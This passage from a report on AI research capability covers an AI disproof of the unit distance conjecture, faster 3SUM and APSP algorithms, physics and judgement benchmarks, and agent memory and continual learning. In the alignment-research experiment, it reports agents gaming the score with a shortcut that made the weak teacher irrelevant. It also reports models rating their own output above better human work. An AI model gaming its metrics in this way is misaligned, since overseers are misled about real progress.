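2. Erdős's grid stays within one number system and gets more of these directions by allowing more prime numbers into the denominators.
3. The model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system, moving through an endless sequence of systems with more and more dimensions.
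4. It took the sequence from a known construction, an infinite class field tower, which keeps a measure of each system's complexity (the root discriminant) within a fixed limit.
5. It selected a bounded region of each system and projected the points onto the plane.

If f is the number of dimensions, the set has n ≤ A^f points and at least B^f/2 unit pairs, where B is larger than A and neither depends on f. The number of unit pairs is therefore at least half of n^(log B / log A), with an exponent greater than 1.

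People chose the problem, but the model selected the approach, which was to try to disprove the conjecture. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians present their own version of the proof and comment on it. One of them, Arul Shankar, reports that most of the model's written reasoning went into looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. Another, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for one himself, using number systems with a limited number of dimensions, without success. Will Sawin explains that the idea looks unpromising because any single number system gives the same count of unit distances as Erdős's grid, so nothing suggests that a sequence of them would do better.

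The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used Codex to improve the writing. OpenAI asked Daniel Litt, who knew the relevant number theory, to check the proof, and he soon convinced himself that it was correct. Alon and colleagues simplified the proof considerably. The model had controlled the behaviour of many primes at once, and Sawin noticed that one was enough. Alon and colleagues also connected the argument to earlier work that the model's paper had not properly cited.

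In the simplified proof, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin later raised it to 1.014114 (Senger, 2026, *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem*). The best proven upper limit is still n^(4/3), so the original question of how many pairs are possible remains open. Sawin also found serious obstacles to using the method to settle two related questions, one about points in three dimensions and the other about the smallest possible number of different distances.

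### How much insight the disproof needed

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, at first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether it might soon "be all over for mathematicians". He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it. If k bits of hints are enough for an expert to complete the proof in time t, the difficulty is roughly 2^k + t, since the expert could otherwise try every possible hint of that length (1,024 of them for ten bits). For the unit distance problem, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's construction, and to use number systems with increasing dimensions while keeping the primes small.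 Gowers suspects that this list is short compared with the hints an expert would have needed to find the best-known proof about distinct distances, by Larry Guth and Nets Katz, which brought several surprising ideas into the subject.

Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one and they had spent as much time on it as they spent studying the model's. Nobody can test this now, and Tsimerman's failed attempt is slight evidence against it. But Wood also points out that without the model's proof there was no particular reason to assemble such a group. Thomas Bloom lists what a human discoverer would have needed: time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove it, faith in other number systems and a good knowledge of class field theory. Each is common enough among mathematicians, but the combination is rare.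 The model met all four conditions, which made it useful even if no single step was beyond a human expert.

Shankar gives the model more credit and considers it capable of "original ingenious ideas". The disagreement is partly about whether an unexpected combination of known methods counts as an original idea. For research assistance, that question matters less than how often the method works, which a published success doesn't show. Wood notes that AI has often produced supposed proofs that turned out to be wrong, and worries that models may learn to convince people faster than they learn to be right. This proof was fairly easy to check because a complete version takes only a few pages. A wrong proof of 200 pages could take an expert weeks to check.

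A second system later came close to the same result with a publicly available model. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a scaffold that ran many agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. Over 15 rounds, the scaffold carried forward partial results, objections and failed attempts, and used them to choose what to try next. Its 22-page draft reached the central structure of OpenAI's solution. The people running it already knew that the conjecture was false, so the problem was a much safer choice than it had been in May. Still, the result suggests that good records and repeated attempts can partly substitute for a stronger model.

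### Faster methods for two textbook problems

The second case began with a different question from the one it answered. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. For the list −7, −2, 1, 4, 6 the answer is yes, because −7 + 1 + 6 = 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps. The textbook method for finding the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had produced improvements too small to lower either exponent. Theorists therefore hypothesized that nobody could lower them, and used these hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard too.

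*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses with an algorithm that Claude discovered. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. This has no practical use yet, because even ignoring the enormous constant factors, n must reach about 10³⁷⁶ before n^1.9992 is half of n². The result matters because it removes the evidence that many other problems are hard, and because the same algorithm speeds up many of them.

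An Anthropic employee was using Claude, in the form of an internal research model, to investigate open problems in the theory of cryptography. One task was to verify and improve some constructions that are secure only if a certain problem about networks is hard to solve. Claude instead found a faster way to solve that supposedly hard problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. The session produced 16 million tokens of output with no human input. The employee chose the area and the starting question, and the model reached a more important result than the one it was asked for. Checking a construction naturally includes attacking the assumption it rests on, but the model still had to pursue the attack much further than its task required.

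Theorists had already shown how to translate both textbook problems into the question of which connections in a network belong to a triangle. Answering it amounts to computing selected entries in the product of two tables of numbers. If the first table has N rows and D columns, and the second has D rows and N columns, their product has N² entries, each of which takes D multiplications to compute. The problem requires only N²/√D of these entries. When D is 100, that is a tenth of them, but computing each one separately takes 10N² multiplications. Known fast methods compute the whole product in only slightly more than N² steps, and N² looked like a natural limit because the product has that many entries.

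Claude's algorithm needs about N²/D^0.063 steps when N is far larger than D. It starts from Don Coppersmith's 1982 method, which repeatedly breaks a product into smaller ones, forming a tree. The algorithm skips every branch that no required entry depends on. Most of the work is in proving that few enough branches remain. Two leading experts, Alman and Vassilevska Williams, had tried something similar with other formulas and failed, so Claude's advantage was finding a formula for which skipping branches works.

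Anthropic shared the algorithm with the two researchers in September 2026, under a confidentiality agreement and with an offer of payment. They replaced one of the model's steps with a translation that theorists already knew, which made the connection to earlier work clearer. They also turned the algorithm into a data structure that answers questions about single entries without knowing in advance which entries it will be asked about, and used it to refute further conjectures. An internal Anthropic model then verified the main results in Lean, including the lemmas and earlier theorems they depend on. The definitions are standard, so there is little risk that they fail to capture the intended meaning.

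Alman and Vassilevska Williams also chose to leave out slightly better exponents that they had obtained with Claude, because the algorithms were much more complicated and they valued a simple presentation more. A program that checks whether an exponent is smaller can't decide whether the improvement is interesting enough to include. Their conclusion is about what other researchers should study next, such as which hypotheses should replace the refuted ones.

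### Fifty calculations in physics

Famous successes can't show how often models succeed, so a set of ordinary research problems is a useful complement. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A leading expert could typically solve one in a day or less, and specialists in neighbouring fields would need much longer. Each agent attempted every problem without hints, once with web search and once without it. These are the numbers solved:

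| Agent | With web search | Without web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web search, GPT-6 Astra cost $116 for the whole set, or about $2.30 per problem. At first it seemed to have made several more mistakes, but the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the agent's answers agreed with the corrected ones. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few problems may be due to chance. Some specialists had also used AI to solve their problems, so their answers aren't all independent of AI.

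The problems are new but require no new theory, and many are variations on recent papers. In one problem, the agent has to find the Page time, a quantity from black hole theory, of a black string in four dimensions. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions, and one of its authors needed about a day to adapt the calculation. Gemini and GLM found the paper but used some of its formulas without adapting them to four dimensions. Models made the same kind of mistake when familiar symbols had new meanings. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, solved the problem correctly.

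No agent solved the problem that gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, the reverse of the other problems. The intended solution required a slightly loose reading of the question, but Chandra and colleagues kept the problem because researchers often have to explain slightly imprecise data. One problem isn't enough to establish a general weakness, but this was the only one in the set that resembled finding a theory rather than using one.

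People had done much of the preparatory work. They chose the questions and, where an answer could take several equivalent forms, added specific numbers so that software could check it. For example, they turned a question about how axions (hypothetical particles) become light into a request for two rates at specified masses. In ordinary research, someone first has to turn a vague question into a calculation like this. If the calculation proves too hard, a good physicist looks for an easier one that is nearly as interesting.

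In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, current agents are poor at changing direction like this. When asked to suggest new problems, the agents concentrated on details that a physicist might find dull. The researchers couldn't quantify this, and they acknowledge that others may see it differently. Their experience is far weaker evidence than the 49 correct answers, but it concerns the part of research that those answers don't test.

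### A research question with a score

*Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave its agents more freedom. The experiment addressed how people might supervise a model more capable than they are. A weak model took the role of the human supervisor and labelled examples, with some mistakes, and a stronger model trained on those labels. The aim was to find training methods that bring out the stronger model's full ability despite the flawed labels.

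The score was the share of the gap between the two models that a method recovered:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here, "teacher" is the weak model's accuracy, "ceiling" is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels, and "student" is the strong model's accuracy after training on the weak model's labels. If these are 60%, 80% and 70%, the method has recovered half of the gap between teacher and ceiling.

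Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days improving methods from earlier research and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for another five days, a combined 800 hours, and recovered 97%. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared findings on a forum and submitted results to a server that returned the score. The effort cost about $18,000. If the two researchers worked eight hours a day, the agents had about seven times as many hours, so the comparison is better evidence of what a company can get from agents in a week than of who is more skilled per hour.

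The results only partly carried over. On new tasks, the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. The agents had worked with small open models, and Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its normal training system. The agents also looked for ways around the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths question was usually right and had the strong model use that, which made the weak teacher irrelevant. Anthropic had to recognise this as cheating, because it would have looked like progress from the score alone.

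Running many quick, small experiments can make up for weak judgement. Suppose 2% of an agent's ideas work. If it tries 100 independent ideas, it has an 87% chance of finding at least one that works. A researcher whose ideas work 20% of the time needs only nine to reach the same chance. Better judgement therefore cuts the number of experiments needed by a factor of about eleven. This hardly matters if each experiment takes an hour on a small model, but it matters a great deal if each takes a month on thousands of chips. Both the agent and the researcher also need a way to tell which idea worked, which the score provided here.

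### Work that staff have to judge

Few people have tested research judgement directly, because it is hard to score. METR included tasks that test it in its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments.

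METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. It also describes newer models such as Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations. That seems to conflict with the staff's view of the evaluations, most likely because a design can narrowly pass METR's bar for quality without being something its researchers would use.

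Designing an evaluation is a good test of judgement because it is ordinary work in AI research and because a plausible design can be worthless. For example, a test of whether models can plan may instead measure how well they follow a format. Results on the philosophy task are harder to interpret. Philosophers often disagree about the quality of an argument, so a model's result depends partly on whose opinion counts as correct.

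In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did reach the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

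A 17-point difference between models with about equal benchmark scores is strong evidence that benchmarks miss something employers care about. It is less clear that they miss judgement. Epoch's employees have learned over months what the organisation considers a good report, and a model starts without that experience. The low marks may reflect missing context as well as poor taste, and Patel's argument about learning on the job also implies that the models would get low marks. Giving the models many of Epoch's past drafts, with the editors' comments, would help separate the two explanations.

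### Why training favours checkable work

Reinforcement learning, the main method behind recent gains in mathematics and programming, is likely to produce this pattern. In a simple version, a model attempts a problem 16 times and a program marks each attempt 1 or 0. If four attempts are right, the average mark is 0.25. Training then makes the steps in the right answers more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the steps in the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to 0.25. A developer can repeat this with a hundred thousand problems because marking takes almost no effort.

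Choosing a research direction offers no comparable signal. The result may take months to arrive, nobody tries the same choice 16 times, and luck affects the outcome. If good directions succeed 30% of the time and mediocre ones 20%, it would take roughly 300 trials of each to tell them apart by the usual statistical standards, and no laboratory completes that many comparable projects in a year.

A developer could ask a person or another model to mark the choices instead. People are slow and expensive, and they may reward proposals that merely sound impressive. A model is faster, but if it rates its own output above better human work, as the models in Hong's trial did, it would pass that bias on to its successor. That bias is probably the most troubling of Epoch's findings for anyone who hopes that models can train their own judgement.

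The broader trends fit this explanation. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI finds faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks exaggerate the models' general ability, because tasks that software can mark are more likely to be included and tend to be tidier than real work.

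Ease of checking only partly explains where models succeed. OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involve writing code for the systems that run its models for users. Code is usually easier to test than most research decisions, so the low figure suggests that large, unfamiliar systems and unclear requirements also cause difficulty. In the unit distance proof, the model kept looking for a counterexample when most experts expected a proof, and no program graded that choice along the way. Training on checkable problems may have taught the model something about which approaches are promising, at least in mathematics.

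### Whether judgement is improving too

Optimists reply that models are only behind in judgement and are catching up. The best direct evidence is METR's evaluation-design task. Newsroom America reports that models went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on it in about a year. METR's staff set demanding, realistic work, so this is a real improvement. But two verbal ratings don't establish a rate of improvement, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

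Progress is easier to see on realistic work. Between March and October 2026, the success rate that OpenAI estimates for its agents on internal research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. These tasks come from the company's own work, so they are much less open to the criticism that benchmarks are too tidy. But they mostly consist of carrying out research that somebody else has decided on, and an agent can get much better at launching experiments without getting better at choosing them.

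Gowers was relieved by the disproof but doesn't expect the relief to last. He guesses that AI will soon be good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions. He also sees no sign in the model's reasoning that it searches for ideas fundamentally less efficiently than people do. His guess deserves some weight because he has studied both mathematics and automated proof for years.

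The evidence so far suggests improvement from a low starting point more strongly than it suggests a permanent barrier, but it gives little indication of how fast models will improve. A more informative test would have models and staff rank a laboratory's proposed experiments before anyone ran them, then compare both rankings with the results. This would make one part of research judgement checkable, so developers could train models on it. They still couldn't use this method to train models to choose questions whose value takes years to become clear.

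## Whether notes and retraining can replace learning from experience

Researchers develop judgement partly by remembering which of their earlier ideas worked. A language model's weights stay fixed while it is in use, so an agent needs another way to benefit from past experiments. The evidence from 2026 suggests that stored text replaces memory for facts fairly well, as long as the agent has the right text when it needs it. Stored programs also preserve some skills. Steady improvement with practice is much harder to reproduce, although the strongest models now learn very quickly within a single session.

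### Why developers don't keep updating the weights

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark built from professional work, describes an agent's learning with a single formula:

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for everything the scaffold stores, e for new experience, and U for the procedure that turns experience into changes. An agent with fixed weights can only change s, for instance by adding a note or code.

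Changing θ can cause catastrophic forgetting. For example, a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at 1, correctly outputs 2 for the inputs (1, 1). Training it to output 3 for (1, 0) raises w₁ to 3, because only w₁ affects that output. The model then gets the new example right but outputs 4 for (1, 1). Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both examples, but training on the new one alone doesn't change w₂.

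In a language model, billions of weights each contribute to many abilities, so training it on new material can make it forget what it learned before. Researchers described this problem in small networks in 1989, and larger models still have it. Transformer reports that developers can reduce the loss by mixing old material into the new training, but this makes every update more expensive. Forgetting isn't always severe. Chargeishvili's small model lost little of its general ability when it learned the physics language FORM. But that was one update on one subject, whereas a person in a new job learns something nearly every day.

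A single conversation also contains little to learn from. If a user thanks the model for a 2,000-token answer, the model can't tell from the thanks which sentences helped. The user may be wrong, or may just enjoy flattery. In training, developers get around this by having a model attempt the same problem many times, but a customer usually asks a question once.

Separate weights for every user would be costly too. A model with a trillion one-byte weights would take up a terabyte, so a million personal copies would take up a million terabytes. Companies also save money by running many users' requests through the same weights at once. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of the extra storage by training a small set of added weights on top of a frozen model. Transformer compares the memory needed for one such adapter to that of a short iPhone video.

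Even with adapters, users could train away a model's safety behavior, by accident or on purpose, and a developer can't test a million versions as carefully as one.

### Fast and slow memory

The brain avoids much of this problem by dividing learning between two regions. The hippocampus, a small structure deep in the brain, stores new experiences quickly. It stores them in groups of neurons that overlap relatively little, so a new memory doesn't automatically overwrite an old one. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes its connections gradually.

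An agent has rough counterparts to the brain's fast and slow learning systems. Its context window and notes take in new information immediately, and its weights hold what it learned slowly from vast amounts of text. Transformer concludes that language models lack an equivalent of the hippocampus, but a file of notes performs at least part of its function. The bigger gap is probably the transfer from notes to weights. The brain consolidates memories automatically, whereas a developer has to select records, turn them into training material and run the training.

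Google researchers have proposed automating the transfer with a form of sleep, according to *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*, an article on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber. While awake, the model works normally and keeps new information in short-term memory. During sleep, it takes no input, moves that information into newly added weights, and practises on material it generates. Adding weights leaves the old ones unchanged, which should limit forgetting.

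### What each substitute keeps

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that makes the options easier to compare. An agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent can run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher if it uses fewer. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some columns change format.

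| Substitute | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| A longer context window | Every query and result so far | Everything, once the session ends or the window overflows |
| A summary of earlier work | The main findings, in far less space | Details that seemed minor, such as which prices are in cents |
| Files and searchable notes | Plenty of detail, across many sessions | Whatever the agent never wrote down or fails to look up |
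| Stored skills | A tested procedure, such as a function that converts every price to dollars | Any warning that the procedure has stopped working after the tables change |
| Weight updates during use | Habits that need no looking up | Possibly some older abilities, and a readable record of what changed |
| Periodic retraining on past work | Lessons from many users and projects | Anything learned since the last training run, and most details of one user's work |

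Several models now have context windows of one or two million tokens, and two million tokens is roughly 25 novels. That is more than enough for 40 questions but not enough for years of work.

Scaffolds usually search notes by similarity in meaning. After the agent writes a note, the scaffold converts it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a new question arrives, the scaffold converts it the same way, finds the notes with the most similar numbers, and puts the best matches, perhaps ten, into the context window. The search can miss a note the agent needs because, for example, a question about the cheapest headphones may not closely resemble a note about the format of a column.

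Scaffolds also differ in what they save. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares several methods by having agents play unfamiliar games repeatedly. Reflexion writes short lessons after each game, including what failed. Agent Workflow Memory extracts multi-step procedures only from successful games, so it leaves out warnings about what not to do.

Some designs update weights during use. Google's Titans adds a small memory module whose weights change when the input is surprising, while the main model's weights stay fixed. Periodic retraining is simpler. A developer collects records of past work, keeps the useful ones, and trains the next version on them together with older material.

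### How a model can write its own training material

SEAL, short for Self-Adapting LLMs, is a well-documented attempt to move new information into the weights automatically. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, had a model rewrite what it read into better study material. Suppose a passage reports that a laboratory replaced its storage system in March because the old one had corrupted files. The method works like this:

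1. The model reads the passage and writes a "self-edit", here a list of implications, such as "files saved before March may be damaged".
2. A program trains a copy of the model on the passage and the self-edit, using LoRA.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program repeats this for five different self-edits and finds the one that led to the best answers.
5. It trains the original model to write more self-edits like that one, then moves on to new passages.

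The inner loop trains the model on its self-edit to produce new weights, θ′ = train(θ, self-edit). The outer loop uses reinforcement learning, with the performance of θ′ as the reward. The model therefore learns to write text that is useful to train on, whether or not a person would consider it a good summary.

Zweiger and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B and short encyclopedia-style passages. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without the passage in its prompt, after training on one passage or on 200 together.

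| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and implications from GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's implications after SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the raw passage did almost nothing, probably because it mostly teaches a model to repeat one wording. Training on restatements of the content helped much more. Learning to write better restatements added another 7.3 points for single passages, but only 2.8 points when the model had to learn 200 passages.

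Even in the best result, the model got more than half of the questions wrong. The passages are simple enough for the model to understand when they are in its context window, so keeping the text there would be better wherever it fits. Each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate. Two rounds of 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage, require 500 evaluations, which would take about four to six hours for a small model if run one at a time. The method also needs questions with known answers for every passage, which ordinary work rarely provides.

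SEAL doesn't solve forgetting either. When Zweiger and colleagues applied one self-edit after another, performance on earlier passages gradually declined, though it didn't collapse. They had included nothing to prevent forgetting. A follow-up, *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, including its scaffold. In SEAL, a self-edit can specify only training data and training settings.

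Later work on the same problem has done better. Researchers at Georgia Tech invented 41 scenarios of events between 2030 and 2035, such as a typhoon striking Japan, with thousands of connected facts. They had another language model turn these into articles, questions, and right and wrong answers. Inc. Russia reports that after training on this material, Llama 3.1 scored 73.67% on questions about the events, compared with 63.32% for one of the best alternative methods. The advantage was largest for questions that connect several events. But the trained models sometimes got exact figures wrong, such as a hurricane's wind speed, and looking those up in a database worked better. Training and notes therefore seem to complement each other.

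A model can also change its weights without training. In a November 2026 experiment, a model with 27 billion weights received a copy of them, graded answers to maths problems and a Python workspace. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), its best edit raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In five of the eight sessions in the main series, the model withdrew its edit. Every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate as continual learning would require.

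### Recall of facts

The 2025 survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* distinguishes factual memory from experiential memory, which an agent gains from its own actions and their results. Factual memory is easier to test and replace.

*RealMem* (Bian, Yao and colleagues, 2026) simulated more than 2,000 conversations about long projects, such as a six-month fitness programme. Several projects ran at once, plans changed, and the user's questions came up naturally. A memory system had to find relevant material from earlier conversations, which GPT-4o then used to answer. A score of 1 means that every answer fully matched the current state of the project.

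| Material given to GPT-4o | Best memory system | Correct material supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Short notes | 0.567 | 0.804 |
| Original conversations | 0.609 | 0.696 |

When the model was given the correct material, it answered better from short notes than from whole conversations, so condensing past conversations doesn't have to make answers worse. When a memory system had to find the material, conversations worked better, probably because they include nearby details that the notes omit. The main weakness was therefore finding the right notes. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, both produced and graded the answers, so the absolute scores are little evidence of how current models would perform.

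Facts also go out of date. If a user moves a deadline from Tuesday to Friday, a search may return both dates. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) therefore requires answers that combine information from several sessions without using anything the user has since changed. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) checks what an agent does, which is a better test for an assistant because an agent could state the new deadline and still schedule the work for the old one.

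Capable agents can make up for simple search methods. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) uses records of past web tasks totalling more than 100 million tokens, about fifty times what the largest common context windows hold. A coding agent that searched these records as files was more accurate than an improved version of the usual similarity search. An agent can try another search term when the first fails. Recall should therefore keep improving as agents improve, even if their weights never change during use.

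### Keeping a skill for the next task

Remembering that some prices are in cents is useful only if the agent applies it to the next question. To measure this, Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start on every problem. They calculated

gain = (score with experience − score from fresh starts) / (maximum score − score from fresh starts)

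An agent that scores 40 out of 100 from fresh starts and 55 with experience has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The benchmark covers six areas, including sales forecasting, poker and working in an unfamiliar codebase. These are some of the results:

| How the system keeps experience | Model | Gain (%) | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in the context window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | $30.40 |
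| Claude Code, which condenses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | $38.60 |
| Notepad that the model edits | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | $31.50 |
| Mem0, a searchable memory | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | $18.30 |
| Full history in the context window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | $18.40 |
| ACE, a playbook updated after each problem | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | $62.80 |
| Notepad that the model edits | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | $14.30 |

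Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems. It beat the notepads and the playbook, but Mem0 did as well when both used the same model. The test also favours long context, because each series has only tens of problems. An agent that works for months couldn't fit its whole history in its context window.

The one advantage of notes was in retention. Asawa and colleagues measured two gains separately: the gain on the first problem after conditions changed, which depends on what an agent retained, and the gain as new feedback came in. Sonnet with a notepad retained the most but was slower to adapt. GPT-5.4 with the full history had almost no gain on those first problems. In the database task, agents often kept early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

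The gains also varied by task. When given its full history, Sonnet clearly improved at forecasting sales and tracking radio transmitters, but barely improved at poker, the codebase or studies of disease. Newer models may do better. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both from early 2026, still hold the top places in Snorkel AI's public ranking for this benchmark, so the ranking probably doesn't cover the latest models yet.

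*Continual Learning Exam* tests agents on longer professional assignments. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. Files, preferences or methods from earlier levels can help in later ones. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed 23.3% of the tasks, even though it could revise each failed submission once after feedback.

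These scores don't separate learning from ability, so they can't establish that agents learn poorly. An agent that had a 76% chance of passing each level it reached, with no benefit from experience, would pass about 47% of all levels and complete about 25% of the tasks, which almost exactly matches the actual results. The tested agent may have learned a lot but faced harder levels, or it may have learned nothing. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) is more informative because agents do series of 100 subtasks both in order, with a growing store of skills, and independently.

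Skills seem to last best when an agent can turn them into code. In Brainfuck, another agent's library helped Sonnet 4.6 where written advice had not. A stored function works the same way every time, whereas a model has to reinterpret a written lesson in each session. Few people could write a function that recognises a promising experiment, though, so code can preserve only part of a researcher's skill.

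### Improving with practice

*Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI* (Jaiswal, 2026), a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether research agents benefit from notebooks shared across tasks. GPT-5.4 agents worked in parallel on six machine-learning tasks, including recognising diseased cassava leaves, telling cats from dogs and training a small language model. The agents made 40 attempts at each task over ten rounds, with at most ten minutes of training per attempt.

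The agents kept detailed notes on each task. After every round, other agent sessions condensed the notes into lessons for similar tasks and then into general research advice. For comparison, Jaiswal gave agents the same number of attempts without the notebooks.

The notebooks improved five of the six results, by 1.0% on average. Accuracy on cassava leaves rose from 83.1% to 84.9%, the largest relative gain. The language model's result barely changed, and the result for ranking plant diseases got slightly worse. If the notebooks had no effect, at least five of six results would still improve about 11% of the time. The agents with notebooks also used extra model calls to write the lessons, so some of the gain may come from the additional thinking.

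Individual notes show more clearly how experience can help. On the cassava task, an agent found that slow data loading was slowing training. The notebooks then included the lesson to check data loading before changing the model. An agent on the cats-and-dogs task followed it, increased the number of loading processes from 8 to 16, and completed about 145 passes through the data instead of 86. The error measure fell by 9.3%.

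The notebooks also kept useful records of failures. One idea for the cats-and-dogs task crashed because of a programming error, and the notes described the attempt as invalid rather than as evidence against the idea. The idea worked once the error was fixed. A technique called weight averaging helped with cats and dogs but failed on plant diseases, so the agents replaced a general recommendation with a conditional one. Jaiswal chose these examples from the records, so they show that notes can improve research decisions but not how often they do.

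Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, ran a broader test with five agents. The test had nine series of three to five related tasks, such as forecasting electricity use or finding the equation behind noisy data. Each task lasted 30 minutes by default. One copy of each agent kept its conversation, files and code from task to task, while another started each task from scratch. The table shows how many points higher the experienced copy scored, on a scale of 0 to 100.

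| Agent | Best score so far, averaged over the time allowed | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

The first measure rewards speed. A solution worth 80 points contributes 40 if the agent finds it after 15 of the 30 minutes, and 72 if after three. All five agents were faster with experience, and Kimi K3 produced its first working solution 9.2 minutes sooner. But the agents that started from scratch mostly caught up. The average lead from experience shrank from 24 points a quarter of the way through to 1.2 at the end.

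Experience therefore gave the agents a head start without making them better at research afterwards. When Qin and colleagues discounted both the time before the first working solution and its quality, no agent kept an advantage. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of experience, since a better start leaves less room to improve. Most comparisons also rest on a single pair of runs, so the small differences are uncertain. Still, Sonnet 4.6 ended up clearly better with experience, so lasting gains are possible.

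In another experiment, agents began each task in a series of forecasting tasks with only written lessons, either from earlier tasks in the series or from unrelated tasks. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds of lessons improved the final results by about the same amount. The lessons may have helped mainly by containing general advice or by encouraging a more careful approach. Jaiswal's comparison didn't test lessons from unrelated tasks, so the same explanation could apply to part of the 1% gain.

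The records also show that experience sometimes made the agents' work worse. Very specific notes led Sonnet to stay with a weaker type of forecasting model, and some agents replaced a sound solution with one that fitted the practice data too closely. The agents may also have had too little practice to benefit much, since each task lasted thirty minutes and the series were short. On the artificial tasks, where the underlying data stayed the same, the speed benefit was larger on later tasks than on the first for every agent except Sonnet. A much longer series would show whether the benefit keeps growing.

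### Learning a game by playing it

ARC-AGI-3 tests faster learning with turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. The games require no specialist knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

The best current models score at or near 100% on the benchmark. ARC Prize, the organisation behind it, lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, all from November 2026. Scores rose suddenly, from 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in July to 99.95% for GPT-6 in September. Many other recent models still score far lower, including Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%.

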